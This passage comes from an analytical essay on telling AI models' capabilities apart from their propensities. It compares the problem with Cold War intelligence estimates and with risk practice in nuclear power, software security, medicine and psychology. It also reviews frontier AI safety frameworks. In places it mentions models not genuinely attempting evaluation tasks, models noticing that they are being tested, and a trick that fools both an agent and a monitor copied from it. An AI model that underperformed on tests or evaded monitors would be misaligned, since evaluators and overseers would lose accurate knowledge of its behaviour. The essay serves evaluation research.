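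The second answer is right about the concept, but it overstates what can be measured. METR stated its conditions and still had no robust figure, because Sol had made too few honest attempts at the longest tasks. More careful definitions wouldn't solve this problem. METR would have to close the loopholes, or find instructions that Sol follows, and then run the tasks again.

How well testers can separate ability from willingness varies from test to test. The share of runs without a real attempt is a rough measure of the remaining uncertainty. If testers can reduce that share to 5%, they know the model's ability to within five percentage points, apart from sampling error. If it is 40%, the range is 40 points wide, and they should report all of it. The range is reliable only if testers can tell which attempts were real, and they may need to see the model's reasoning or internal workings to do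 that.

The separation is most useful for judging misuse. An attacker who can remove a model's refusals can make it attempt the task, so the developer should look at *k* and assume that *t* is 1. When a model acts alone, the developer also needs to know how often it would try, and a test that asks the model to do its best doesn't measure that.

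## What happened when states relied on capability or on intention

Developers have only a few years' experience of judging what a model can do and whether it will try. Governments have judged each other's capabilities and intentions for much longer, and historians can now compare some of their estimates with what happened. Smith expected estimates of capability to be more reliable than estimates of intention. But in the 1950s he was deputy chairman of the CIA board that reviewed the main American estimates of Soviet forces, and several of those estimates were badly wrong.

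### Bombers that never appeared

At a 1955 air display, the Soviet Union showed the Bison, a jet bomber that looked capable of reaching the United States. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, apparently the same ten aircraft flew past in different formations, so observers thought they had seen at least 20. Because some aircraft are always out of service, that count suggested a total of up to 40. From 1955 to 1957, American agencies projected a Soviet force of 700 to 800 heavy bombers. Raymond Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, reports that the Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus 50 fitted out as tankers.

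The miscount itself added only about 30 aircraft, but the forecast was too high by at least 500. Most of the error came from assumed production, because analysts took the display as a sign of a crash programme and raised their estimates of future factory output.

Those production figures also depended on a forecast of what Soviet leaders would choose to build. In March 1956, the agencies estimated the Soviet Union's "gross capabilities" for attacking the United States up to mid-1959. They reasoned that Soviet leaders would think it essential to be able to strike American nuclear forces, would have to rely mainly on aircraft for this, and would therefore put substantial effort into long-range bombers. They warned that the Soviet Union might concentrate on missiles instead, and by the late 1950s it had decided to do so.

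The agencies made the opposite mistake about medium bombers, which could reach Europe and Asia but not most American targets. They expected about 700 by 1958, and by 1960 the Soviet Union had more than twice as many. Garthoff thinks this happened because Americans cared most about attacks on America and assumed that Soviet planners did too, while Soviet planners worried about the hostile forces on their own borders. A general habit of exaggeration would have made both forecasts too high, so this underestimate supports his view that assumptions about Soviet intent caused much of the error.

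### Missile forecasts, too high and then too low

After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, American attention moved to missiles. The forecasts and actual numbers below come from Garthoff, and all count launchers ready for use.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
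| August 1960 | Up to 700 by mid-1963 | At most 209 |
| June 1961 | Up to 400 by mid-1964 | About 209 |
| October 1963 | 400 to 700 by 1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400 to 700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500 to 1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |

In the early years there was almost nothing to count. In an internal study, the CIA (1975) credits its late-1959 estimates with giving a realistic date for the first deployment and shifting attention from missiles to launchers, which mattered more militarily. But the agencies still forecast hundreds too many.

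The Soviet Union carried out no ICBM tests for a long period in 1958 and 1959, and American analysts disagreed about why. CIA, army and navy analysts thought the missile had unsolved problems. Air force analysts thought it had none and that the Soviet Union was already deploying it rapidly. In June 1961 the air force was still forecasting up to 1,450 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1966, a number the Soviet Union reached only in 1971. Satellite photographs taken in 1961 settled the argument. Soviet leaders had put only a handful of the bulky early missiles into service because they were waiting for a better one. Assumptions about intent were only partly to blame for the error, which Garthoff also attributes to uncertainty about test results and factory capacity.

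Assumptions about Soviet intentions were a larger part of the error after 1963. By then analysts had good photographs, so their estimates of Soviet missile numbers for the current year and the next few were accurate. Their forecasts for six or ten years ahead were far too low because they assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack.

Intelligence officers leaned towards the worst plausible case because they thought an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only mean more protection than necessary. Garthoff objects that American reactions could enlarge the threat they were meant to meet. The United States added 1,060 missiles and bombers to its strategic forces from 1963 to 1967, and the Soviet Union added 1,050 in the next five years. The similar totals don't prove that one increase caused the other. *Previously Classified Interviews with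 Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) made public a 1995 Pentagon-sponsored study that gives Garthoff's objection some support. In it, former Soviet officials said they had sought more ICBMs because they believed the United States was trying to stay ahead.

### The attack that Egypt was too weak to make

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Israeli military intelligence knew that such an attack was possible but thought it unlikely. The Agranat Commission (1974), Israel's official inquiry, found that Egypt had disguised its preparations as an exercise, and that analysts began to doubt their view only the day before the war. Even then they put the probability of war at "low" or "lower than low". Their director changed his mind early on the morning of the attack.

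Before the 1973 war, Israeli analysts inferred Egypt's intention from its capability, though people often cite the case as one in which a state saw an enemy's capability and misjudged its intention. Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission* describes the analysts' "concept", which was that Egypt would attack only if it had the air power to take on the Israeli air force. Egypt lacked that power, so they concluded that it wouldn't attack. They assumed that Egypt wouldn't start a war it expected to lose. American analysts had considered that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, might start such a war, according to Penney's *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*. They also concluded that there would be no attack, and an official American review that December called their conclusions "starkly" wrong.

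Smith had warned that an enemy action should rarely be disregarded just because it would have bad consequences for the enemy. The Israeli estimate disregarded a move for that reason, even though it could kill thousands of people. Historians still disagree about how to divide the blame, and some think a low opinion of Egypt's army did more harm than a misreading of Sadat. If they are right, the analysts also misjudged net capability.

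More spies might not have helped. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*, at least 93% of Egyptian officers didn't know on 4 October that their country was about to attack, so most could have truthfully told an Israeli agent that they knew of no such plan. The Soviet Union's evacuation of Russian families from Egypt and Syria was better evidence. The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission* recounts that the commission faulted the intelligence director for not fully disclosing the evacuation.

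American agencies had made a similar mistake in 1962, when they agreed that Soviet leaders probably wouldn't put long-range missiles in Cuba. That error did less harm because American aircraft kept photographing the island and found the missiles before the sites were complete.

Knowing about a past intelligence failure does not by itself prevent another. Bar (2024) reports in *7 October* that the head of Israel's signals intelligence unit warned his staff in September 2023, two weeks before Hamas took Israel by surprise, that the failure of 1973 could happen again.

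### Team B

By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States, and critics thought the CIA was taking the threat too lightly. In 1976 the agency's director, George Bush, let outside panels examine the same secret data as the official analysts. The panel on Soviet objectives, led by the Harvard professor Richard Pipes, became known as Team B.

In its report, Team B attacked the official estimates for "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders would behave as Americans would in their place. Americans mostly saw nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the official analysts read the Soviet build-up as a deterrent. Team B concluded from Soviet doctrine, past conduct and the scale of the weapons programmes that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. It thought the danger might peak between 1980 and 1983. The National Institute for Public Policy's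 *From the Archives* (2025) reprints part of the report with a sympathetic introduction.

Several of its claims were specific enough to check:

| Team B's view in 1976 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984 | 235 |
| The Soviet Union would field a mobile defence against missiles | It didn't |
| It was a serious concern that SS-20 missiles might become ICBMs | The Soviet Union converted none |
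| The needs of the civilian economy were not holding back strategic forces and were unlikely to | Leaders had just cut the rate of military spending and didn't raise it for nine years |

The Backfire forecast, quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1993), was wrong about how fast the bombers would be built, though almost 500 were eventually built, according to The Space Review. Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms were wrong, and that the errors always overstated the threat.

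Team B's reasoning made such errors likely. It treated the size of the Soviet forces as evidence of ambitious aims, then treated those aims as a reason to expect further growth, so overestimating one would lead it to overestimate the other. It also found the lack of intelligence on a new Soviet method of detecting submarines ominous. But a lack of intelligence is evidence of a secret programme only if it is more likely when the programme exists than when it doesn't, and it is usually less likely. A tester who took every failure by an AI model as a sign of hidden ability would make the same mistake.

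The evidence on intentions from the interviews with former Soviet officials is more mixed. The Soviet Union had wanted more ICBMs than the United States, as Team B believed. But its commanders understood that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe, and a 1968 Defence Ministry study had found that the Soviet Union couldn't win one even by striking first. Some of the build-up may have had no strategic purpose, since the weapons industry delivered more than the armed services asked for. Recollections gathered years later can be selective, and the Pentagon official who sponsored the interview study doubted its conclusions about the weapons industry.

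Even a correct forecast of Soviet forces wouldn't have shown what those forces could achieve. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) argues that being able to attack American missile silos would probably have brought the Soviet Union no political gains, because the result of an attack was so uncertain and the surviving American forces were so powerful. Team B worried about what Smith calls a gross capability.

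Team B was right that official analysts had built American assumptions into their forecasts, and the low missile estimates of the 1960s are good evidence of that. But it replaced a doubtful assumption about Soviet aims with a worse one, and the panel had no member who would argue against the new one. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* credits Team B with some valid criticisms, especially on technical questions, but faults the exercise for choosing members from only one part of the range of opinion.

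### The warning before the invasion of Ukraine

In the autumn of 2021, American intelligence agencies correctly concluded that Vladimir Putin was preparing a large-scale attack on Ukraine. Russia was massing troops near the border, but it had done the same that spring without invading. The build-up showed that Russia could invade but gave little indication of whether it would.

*Recalibrating U.S. Intelligence Strategy for an Uncertain Global Order* (Bick and Potter, 2026) reports that the agencies reached their conclusion only after they obtained specific intelligence about Moscow's plans. That summer Putin had published a long essay on the unity of Russians and Ukrainians, which caused alarm but convinced few people that an invasion was close. Days before the attack, he told the German chancellor that he would pull troops back. Anyone watching the troops could check that promise, so evidence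 of capability was still useful after the plans were known.

The same agencies had failed to foresee Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 and its intervention in Syria in 2015. Bick and Potter think they relied too much on precedent, underestimated Putin's appetite for risk and paid too little attention to his public statements. He had reportedly threatened as early as 2003 to occupy Crimea and much of eastern Ukraine. It is easy in hindsight to find the threats a leader carried out, and Bick and Potter accept that leaders also bluff. Their narrower advice is more convincing. They suggest treating consistent statements as a guide to a leader's long-term aims, but not to when or how he will act.

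Success on intention didn't bring success on capability. Many American officials expected Russian forces to take Kyiv within days, and they never took it.

### What leaders and agencies look at

The agencies in these cases kept returning to weapons, even when the question was what somebody wanted. Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist, studied this habit in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013). She compared three explanations of how observers judge an opponent's long-term political aims:

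- **Capabilities.** Observers look at whether the opponent's armed forces are growing or shrinking.
- **Behaviour.** They look at actions that would be expensive to fake, such as withdrawing from a foreign war or signing a binding treaty.
- **Selective attention.** What they notice depends on who they are. Leaders rely on their own theories and on vivid impressions, especially from meeting the other side. Intelligence agencies rely on what they know best, which is usually the opponent's weapons.

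An arms control treaty can show whether observers judge an opponent by its behaviour or its capability. They should change their minds when the opponent signs if they judge by behaviour, but only once the weapons are gone if they judge by capability.

Yarhi-Milo applied such tests to how the Carter administration and the second Reagan administration viewed the Soviet Union, and to how Britain viewed Nazi Germany before the Second World War. She reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed former officials. For each case she checked whether judgments changed when an explanation predicted they would, and what reasons people gave at the time. Selective attention fitted best overall. This result is more impressive because two of the cases should have favoured its rivals. Germany's rapid rearmament in the 1930s should have suited the capabilities explanation, and Mikhail Gorbachev's very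 costly steps in the 1980s should have suited the behaviour explanation.

Three cases are few, and all concern democracies judging dictatorships. Selective attention is also a flexible explanation, since almost any evidence might strike some leader as vivid. Yarhi-Milo doesn't ask whether the observers were right, so her study can't show which evidence misleads less. It does suggest that an agency's estimate of intention may depend on its estimate of capability. If so, Singer's formula, which multiplies the two, counts the same evidence twice. AI evaluators could likewise start to treat high capability scores as a sign of bad tendencies if they are much better at measuring skill than behaviour.

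### False alarms and second chances

These cases are a poor sample because historians remember the ones in which somebody was surprised or badly wrong. Garthoff mentions four occasions on which American agencies could watch Soviet forces gather but couldn't say whether Moscow would use them. Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in 1979, but stayed out of Poland in 1980 and 1981. An analyst who predicted an invasion at every build-up would have been right two times out of four. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for that success rate runs from about 7% to 93%.

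Other false alarms lasted for years. In November 1950, American agencies warned of a "grave danger of war" with the Soviet Union and expected its relative strength to peak in about 1952. Estimates of what a Soviet attack could do were usually for a date one and a half to two years ahead, and that date kept moving back. Some alarms that seemed false may have been correct, because a government that is warned can prepare, and the enemy may then call off the attack.

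These cases therefore don't show which kind of estimate is less misleading. Smith was right about forces that somebody could photograph, but long-range forecasts of capability were sometimes too high and sometimes too low because they depended on guesses about what Soviet leaders wanted. Judgments that an enemy wouldn't act did the most sudden damage in 1973, and nearly did so in 1962.

AI evaluators can put copies of a model in the same situation 1,000 times, whereas no intelligence agency could rerun October 1973 to see how often Sadat would have attacked. If the model misbehaves in about half the runs, they can estimate its rate of misbehaviour in that situation to within about three percentage points. They can also change one detail and test it again, or read the model's written reasoning, their closest equivalent to captured plans. Smith preferred capability mainly because intentions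 are so much harder to estimate, and that reason is therefore weaker for a model than for a government.

Running a model 1,000 times in one situation is weak evidence of how it will behave in a different one, and all those runs still count as only one case when predicting how the next model will behave. Being able to copy a model doesn't remove the need to guess about intent either. When OpenAI tested the limits of what gpt-oss could do, it had to assume an attacker willing to spend over a million dollars, and a forecast of what models will do in two years depends on what developers choose to build. The agencies that overestimated Soviet bombers in 1956 at least wrote their assumptions about Soviet aims on the opening pages, so readers could see which ones to check as new evidence came in.

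## How engineering, computer security, medicine and psychology divide the two

Governments face few surprise attacks, so they learn slowly which estimates to trust. Engineers, security teams, doctors and psychologists also separate what could happen from what usually happens, and most of them have far more cases to learn from.

### Nuclear plants

The owner of a nuclear plant can't prepare for every conceivable attack, so the regulator describes the attackers that the plant must be able to defeat. This description is called the design basis threat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had such threats in its rules since 1979. They cover sabotage and the theft of nuclear material, and plants must defend against them with "high assurance". The public version includes well-trained attackers, help from an insider, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks, but details such as the number of attackers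 are secret. Mock attackers test each plant's guards at least once every three years.

The method assumes a particular attacker, as evaluators do when they match test conditions to an actor, and it leaves out how often such attackers appear. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide which attacks the threat includes. NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) revised the threat but left out attacks by aircraft, which the regulator thought other parts of the government should prevent. Reactors still had to prepare for them to some extent. Two years later, a separate rule required procedures for specific aircraft threats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014).

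Nuclear engineers treat design-basis accidents, such as a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe, similarly. They assume the accident happens and show that the plant would cope even if one safety component also failed. The owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had prepared for a tsunami of up to 5.7 metres, but the one that struck in March 2011 reached about 14 metres, and three reactors melted down.

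Probabilistic risk assessment instead asks how often each chain of failures is likely to happen. Engineers start with an event such as a power cut, list the safety systems that could then work or fail, and multiply the probabilities along each path. In an invented example, a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, each of its two backup generators fails 2% of the time, and if both fail, the staff have a 20% chance of not restoring power before the reactor melts. If the generators fail independently, the yearly risk is

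$$0.05 \times 0.02^2 \times 0.20 = 0.000004$$

or one meltdown in 250,000 years. But suppose that a tenth of each generator's failures come from a shared cause, such as a flood that disables both. The chance that both fail rises from 0.04% to about 0.23%, and the risk rises to one meltdown in about 43,000 years. The generators are as reliable as before, but the risk is almost six times as high.

In 1975 the NRC published the first large study of this kind, which estimated that a reactor would melt down about once in 20,000 years of operation. It found that small leaks contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that had dominated safety analysis. Four years later, the water supply to the steam generators failed at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened and stuck, cooling water escaped through it, and the operators made the accident worse. The 1975 study had drawn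 attention to this kind of accident because it averaged over many possible accidents instead of considering only the largest pipe break.

The study's overall figure has proved less accurate. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for a combined total of roughly 14,500 years, so at the study's rate we would expect 0.7 meltdowns. There were five, in three accidents. Even counting accidents instead of reactors, the chance of three or more would have been only about 4%. The test is somewhat unfair, because the study examined two American plants and Chernobyl had a very different design. But at Fukushima one wave caused three of the meltdowns, which shows how much a shared cause can matter.

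### Severe flaws and exploited flaws

A company's security team may face tens of thousands of newly published software flaws a year and have time to fix only some. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each flaw a severity score from 0 to 10. The basic score depends on how an attacker could reach the flaw, whether the attack would require a password or a victim's help, and how much damage it could do. According to the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, the basic scores start from "generalized, worst-case assumptions", which users can adjust to their own circumstances. The American standards agency NIST warns in *Vulnerability Metrics* that CVSS "is not a measure of risk".

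The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will try to exploit a software flaw in the next 30 days. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes its third version, which was trained on 6.4 million observations of attackers using 12,243 flaws. It uses 1,477 facts about each flaw, such as its age, the maker of the affected software and whether anyone has published code to exploit it. Any recorded attempt counts, whether or not it succeeded, so EPSS predicts what attackers will try, while the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) describes what they could do if they succeeded.

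The two systems often rank different flaws highest. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, reconstructed both scores for 38,368 flaws published in 2025, as the scores stood 30 days after each flaw's publication. They took the top 5% by each score, or 1,919 flaws, and only 268 appeared on both lists. They then checked which flaws the US government added to its catalogue of known exploited flaws over the next 180 days.

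| Test | Share of flaws selected | Exploited flaws caught by CVSS | Exploited flaws caught by EPSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and colleagues: all published flaws, December 2022 | About 15% | 33.5% | 90.4% |
| Martinuz and Ceravolo: new flaws, March to December 2025 | 5% | 5 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| Martinuz and Ceravolo: new flaws, January to March 2026 | 5% | 4 of 11 | 3 of 11 |

Choosing 5% of the 2025 flaws at random would have caught two of the 40 on average, so both systems did better than chance, EPSS by much more. Its advantage was far larger in the test by Jacobs and colleagues, who help to develop it. In that test, fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would have covered 82% of the exploited flaws but required fixing 58% of all flaws. A team using EPSS could have reached the same coverage by fixing 7%.

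The tests differ in what they count as exploitation and in the age of the flaws. Jacobs and colleagues included old flaws, many of which attackers had been using for years. Martinuz and Ceravolo included only flaws that had been public for a month and weren't yet in the government's catalogue. A system that learns from past attacks probably has an easier task when attackers have already used the flaw. Even in 2025, 21 of the 40 exploited flaws were on neither list.

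CVSS, by contrast, gives too many flaws the same high score. In the 2025 test, 3,743 flaws tied at 9.8, but only 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the list were left for them. Martinuz and Ceravolo gave these places to the flaws published first. Other ways of breaking the tie could have caught between three and nine exploited flaws, still well below 16. For early 2026, the range was one to five, so the tie-breaking method alone could determine which system came out ahead.

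Both scores changed for the flaw CVE-2025-68613. A week after its publication in December 2025, it had a CVSS severity score of 9.9 and an EPSS probability of 3.5%, and both systems would have selected it. By day 30, the reconstruction used the American vulnerability database's score of 8.8 instead of the 9.9, which came from another organisation, so the flaw dropped off the CVSS list. Its EPSS probability had risen to 63.8%. The government listed it as exploited in March.

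*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) is more critical of EPSS. It compared four scoring systems on 600 flaws in Microsoft products and found that they agreed very little. Fewer than 20% of the flaws that the government listed as exploited had ever had an EPSS probability above 50% before they were listed. This shows that a team shouldn't wait for a score above 50%, but it doesn't show that EPSS ranks flaws badly. Exploitation is rare, so a flaw with a 10% probability may still deserve attention before almost all the others.

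EPSS also depends on what its sensors can detect. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that these mostly pick up attacks over networks that match a known pattern, and are less suited to detecting attacks on medical or industrial equipment. EPSS also can't score a flaw that has no public identifier, as the security centre CERT/CC noted in a critique of the second version. A quiet, targeted attack through an unknown flaw would therefore be missing from both its predictions and its record of what happened.

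American federal agencies must now consider both severity and likelihood when they prioritize security flaws. In 2026 the cybersecurity agency CISA ordered them to set priorities by whether a system is exposed, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it would give them.

### Treatments that work if people follow them

Medical researchers distinguish efficacy, how well a treatment works under ideal conditions, from effectiveness, how well it works in ordinary care. In an efficacy trial, they choose patients carefully, control the dose and supervise closely. An effectiveness trial includes more varied patients, some with other illnesses, under normal medical supervision. *Efficacy, effectiveness, and behavior change trials in exercise research* distinguishes the two by adherence. Efficacy concerns people who actually receive the treatment,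 while effectiveness concerns everyone who is offered it.

The contraceptive pill can work much better than it does in typical use. By standard American estimates, about 3 in 1,000 women who take it exactly as directed become pregnant in the first year. Among all women who use it, including those who miss pills, the figure is about 70 in 1,000, some 23 times as high. For the contraceptive implant, which works for years without any action by the user, both figures are about 1 in 1,000. The gap for the pill therefore comes mostly from how people use it, and a design that requires less of them almost removes the gap.

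Trials can also differ in what they compare the treatment with. *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention* recounts an example from Schwartz and Lellouch, who introduced the distinction between explanatory and pragmatic trials. A cancer patient takes a drug for 30 days before radiotherapy to make the radiotherapy work better. Researchers testing whether the drug has this effect would make the comparison group wait 30 days before radiotherapy too. If they were testing whether doctors should use the drug, they would give the comparison group radiotherapy at once, as doctors normally do. The drug could pass the first test and fail the second if the 30-day delay did more harm than the drug did good.

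Effectiveness isn't always lower than efficacy. *The Concept of Clinical Economics and its Relation with Effectiveness* points out that a treatment may do better in practice than in a trial, depending on how doctors and patients choose it. If doctors give a drug mainly to the patients most likely to benefit, for example, its average benefit can be higher than in a trial that assigned it at random.

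Researchers weaken the distinction by applying the labels "efficacy" and "effectiveness" loosely. *Differences between the real and the desired worlds in the results* scored 844 randomised trials on how closely they resembled ordinary care. About 44% fell into a middle category nearer to efficacy and another 44% into one nearer to effectiveness. Most trials therefore mix the two, and a reader has to check the patients, supervision and comparison in each one instead of relying on its label.

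### Supermarket cashiers at their best

The psychologist Lee Cronbach divided tests into those of maximum performance, such as intelligence tests, in which people do their best, and those of typical performance, such as questionnaires about habits, which record what people usually do. Klehe and Latham (2008), in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, connect his distinction with the study of people at work by Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli (1988).

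Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli measured the typical and maximum speeds of 1,370 supermarket cashiers. Electronic tills recorded typical speed as the number of items each cashier scanned per minute over weeks of ordinary work. For maximum speed, the cashiers scanned standard trolleys of groceries in a test, knowing that the researchers were measuring them. The correlation between the two speeds was about 0.14 among new cashiers and 0.32 among experienced ones, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

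These correlations are very low for two measures of the same activity. If both speeds follow a normal distribution and *r* is their correlation, the chance that the faster of two cashiers in the test is also the faster in daily work is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

This gives about 54% for new cashiers and 60% for experienced ones, where chance would give 50%. A manager who hired the fastest cashiers in the test would do only slightly better than chance at picking those who worked fastest every day.

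According to Sackett and colleagues, people perform at their maximum when they know that somebody is evaluating them, accept an instruction to try as hard as they can, and have to keep it up only briefly. Ordinary work usually lacks all three conditions. The difference between a cashier's maximum and typical speed reflects more than motivation. On a normal day, a cashier also deals with queues, awkward payments and customers who want to talk, and a fast worker may handle these badly. A short speed test also leaves out stamina, which is partly an ability.

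### Who sets the conditions and who finds the errors

All four fields define the most that could happen by holding some conditions fixed, but the conditions differ between fields. The fields also differ in how soon people find out that an estimate was wrong.

| Field | What the estimate of "could" holds fixed | Who sets the conditions | How errors come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The attacker or accident that the plant must withstand | A regulator | Mock attacks, inspections and, rarely, real accidents |
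| Computer security | The features of the flaw, under worst-case assumptions | An international association of security teams; many organisations then assign the scores | Records of attacks, often within weeks |
| Medicine | The patients, the dose and the level of supervision | Researchers, often under a regulator's rules | Trials in ordinary care and patient records |
| Psychology | The task, its length and the instruction to try hard | The researcher or employer | Comparison with records of daily work |

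Fast correction seems to matter more than the quality of the original definition. EPSS began in 2019 as a 16-variable formula that fitted into a spreadsheet. Its developers could see every month which flaws attackers had used, and by June 2026 they had released a fifth version. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the fifth version scored 0.633 and the fourth 0.514 on the same data, on a scale where random guesses score about 0.025 and perfect predictions score 1. By contrast, nuclear engineers have had only a handful of meltdowns to learn from.

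### What carries over to AI models

The cashier study is the closest parallel to AI evaluation. Evaluators measuring a model's maximum performance tell it to do its best on a fairly short task, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. These are the three conditions of maximum performance, so there is little reason to expect models to rank the same in tests as in daily use. Evaluators could check this as Sackett and colleagues did, by comparing test results with records of ordinary work. Developers hold those records, so they would have to make the comparison themselves or give outsiders access.

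AI evaluations also produce ties at the top of the scale. The two models that took control of AISI's hardest network in every completed run are tied, much as the 3,743 flaws that scored 9.8 were. Evaluators who break the tie by cost have to ask whether cost matters for the risk they are assessing.

The NRC keeps details of its design basis threat secret, just as OpenAI didn't publish its internal thresholds for gpt-oss, but the NRC rather than the plant's owner chooses the attacker used to test a nuclear plant. A government could likewise specify an attacker's skills, budget and number of attempts for AI tests. It would have to revise the description much more often, since a cheaper model or a new harness can give an amateur abilities he lacked a few months earlier.

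An instruction not to contact outsiders is a safeguard that works only when the model follows it, much as the pill works only when people take it. A network with no outside connection is more like the implant. It doesn't depend on the model's compliance, so the result of a good test is more likely to hold in use.

The main feature of these fields that AI evaluation lacks is a large, known population of past events. EPSS can learn from thousands of flaws that attackers have already used. Nobody has a comparable count of serious harm by AI models, and the existing records mostly concern older models. The 2025 test of EPSS suggests that even with millions of observations, many new cases are hard to predict. A contraceptive pill also stays the same for decades, so doctors can keep improving their estimate of how well it works, whereas developers have usually replaced an AI model by the time anyone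 has a year of data on it.

Probabilistic risk assessment can partly make up for a lack of past disasters. Engineers used it to estimate the risk of meltdowns from records of ordinary pumps and valves before many meltdowns had happened. Evaluators could likewise estimate how often a model attempts something forbidden, how often a monitor misses the attempt, and how often the attempt succeeds. But multiplying these rates assumes that the failures are independent. Copies of one model share the same weaknesses, so if the monitor is a copy of the agent, whatever misleads the agent may also mislead the monitor. Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden action in 1% of tasks and the monitor misses 2% of such attempts in tests. If the failures are independent, there will be undetected attempts in 2 of every 10,000 tasks. If a tenth of the attempts come from a trick that always fools both copies, and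 the monitor still misses 2% of the rest, the figure rises to about 12 in 10,000.

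## How the two estimates enter decisions about releasing a model

After estimating how often an agent attempts something forbidden and how often a monitor misses it, a developer must decide whether those rates are low enough to release the model. Many large developers have made part of that decision in advance by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could help cause severe harm. They test new models against these thresholds and promise stronger safeguards for any model that reaches one. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of the twelve companies with published safety policies used such thresholds.

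### What happens when a model reaches a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. Each field has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches Critical would create a new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, for example, a Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and exploit them without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal.

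In biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it also needs safeguards during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

OpenAI begins with automated tests, setting warning scores in advance. Experts may then investigate further. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders decide. To find out what an attacker could get out of the model, the testers use a version that rarely refuses, with its highest settings and the best available harness. OpenAI treats the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

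Propensity plays no part up to this point. It enters when OpenAI has to show that its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI considers malicious users separately from a misaligned model, which would do harm on its own, and lists claims that it could make about each:

| Danger | Claim that OpenAI could make | What the claim depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | Users can't get dangerous help, because the model refuses and resists tricks | Net capability |
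| | Monitors catch misuse before it does too much harm | Safeguards |
| | Only trustworthy people have access | Users' intentions |
| Misaligned model | The model can't carry out harmful tasks by itself | Capability |
| | It avoids harm in new situations, or reliably follows instructions that rule harm out | Propensity |
| | People and other AI systems detect and stop harmful actions | Safeguards |
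| | It lacks the access that it would need | Affordances |

Good behaviour is therefore one of several ways to justify releasing a model that has reached a threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that framework, notes that only the cybersecurity thresholds trigger safeguards against misalignment. It also objects that OpenAI doesn't specify a level of assurance. OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but gives no number for what is sufficient, so two careful people could reach opposite decisions from the same test results.

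Google DeepMind also starts from capability. In version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, as quoted by METR, each threshold is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm if nobody took measures to prevent it. One group of thresholds covers misalignment, so Google DeepMind starts from capability even when the worry is what a model might do unprompted.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which version 3.0 replaced in February 2026, had two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons, and the higher one if it could substantially help a moderately well-funded state programme. The thresholds differ in whom the model helps as well as how much it can do, so tests on novices can't show whether a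 model has reached the higher one.

### What the EU's Code requires

Measure 4.1 of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which METR quotes, requires developers that sign the Code to define tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do. The definitions may also include propensities, estimates of risk and other suitable measures. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached.

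OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company meets the Code and a similar California law. Its highest tier for cyberattacks has almost the same wording as the Critical threshold. Once OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, it had a model at the top of its published scale, so it would need a fourth tier to satisfy Measure 4.1.

The framework also has tiers for loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. These tiers rank models by how well they can work independently and evade monitors, not by how often they try to do so. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. It has no settled tiers for harmful manipulation, such as influencing elections, and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Monitoring after release relies on the model's observed behaviour in use, so some people may be harmed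 before a problem is found.

### Gross and net capability in testing

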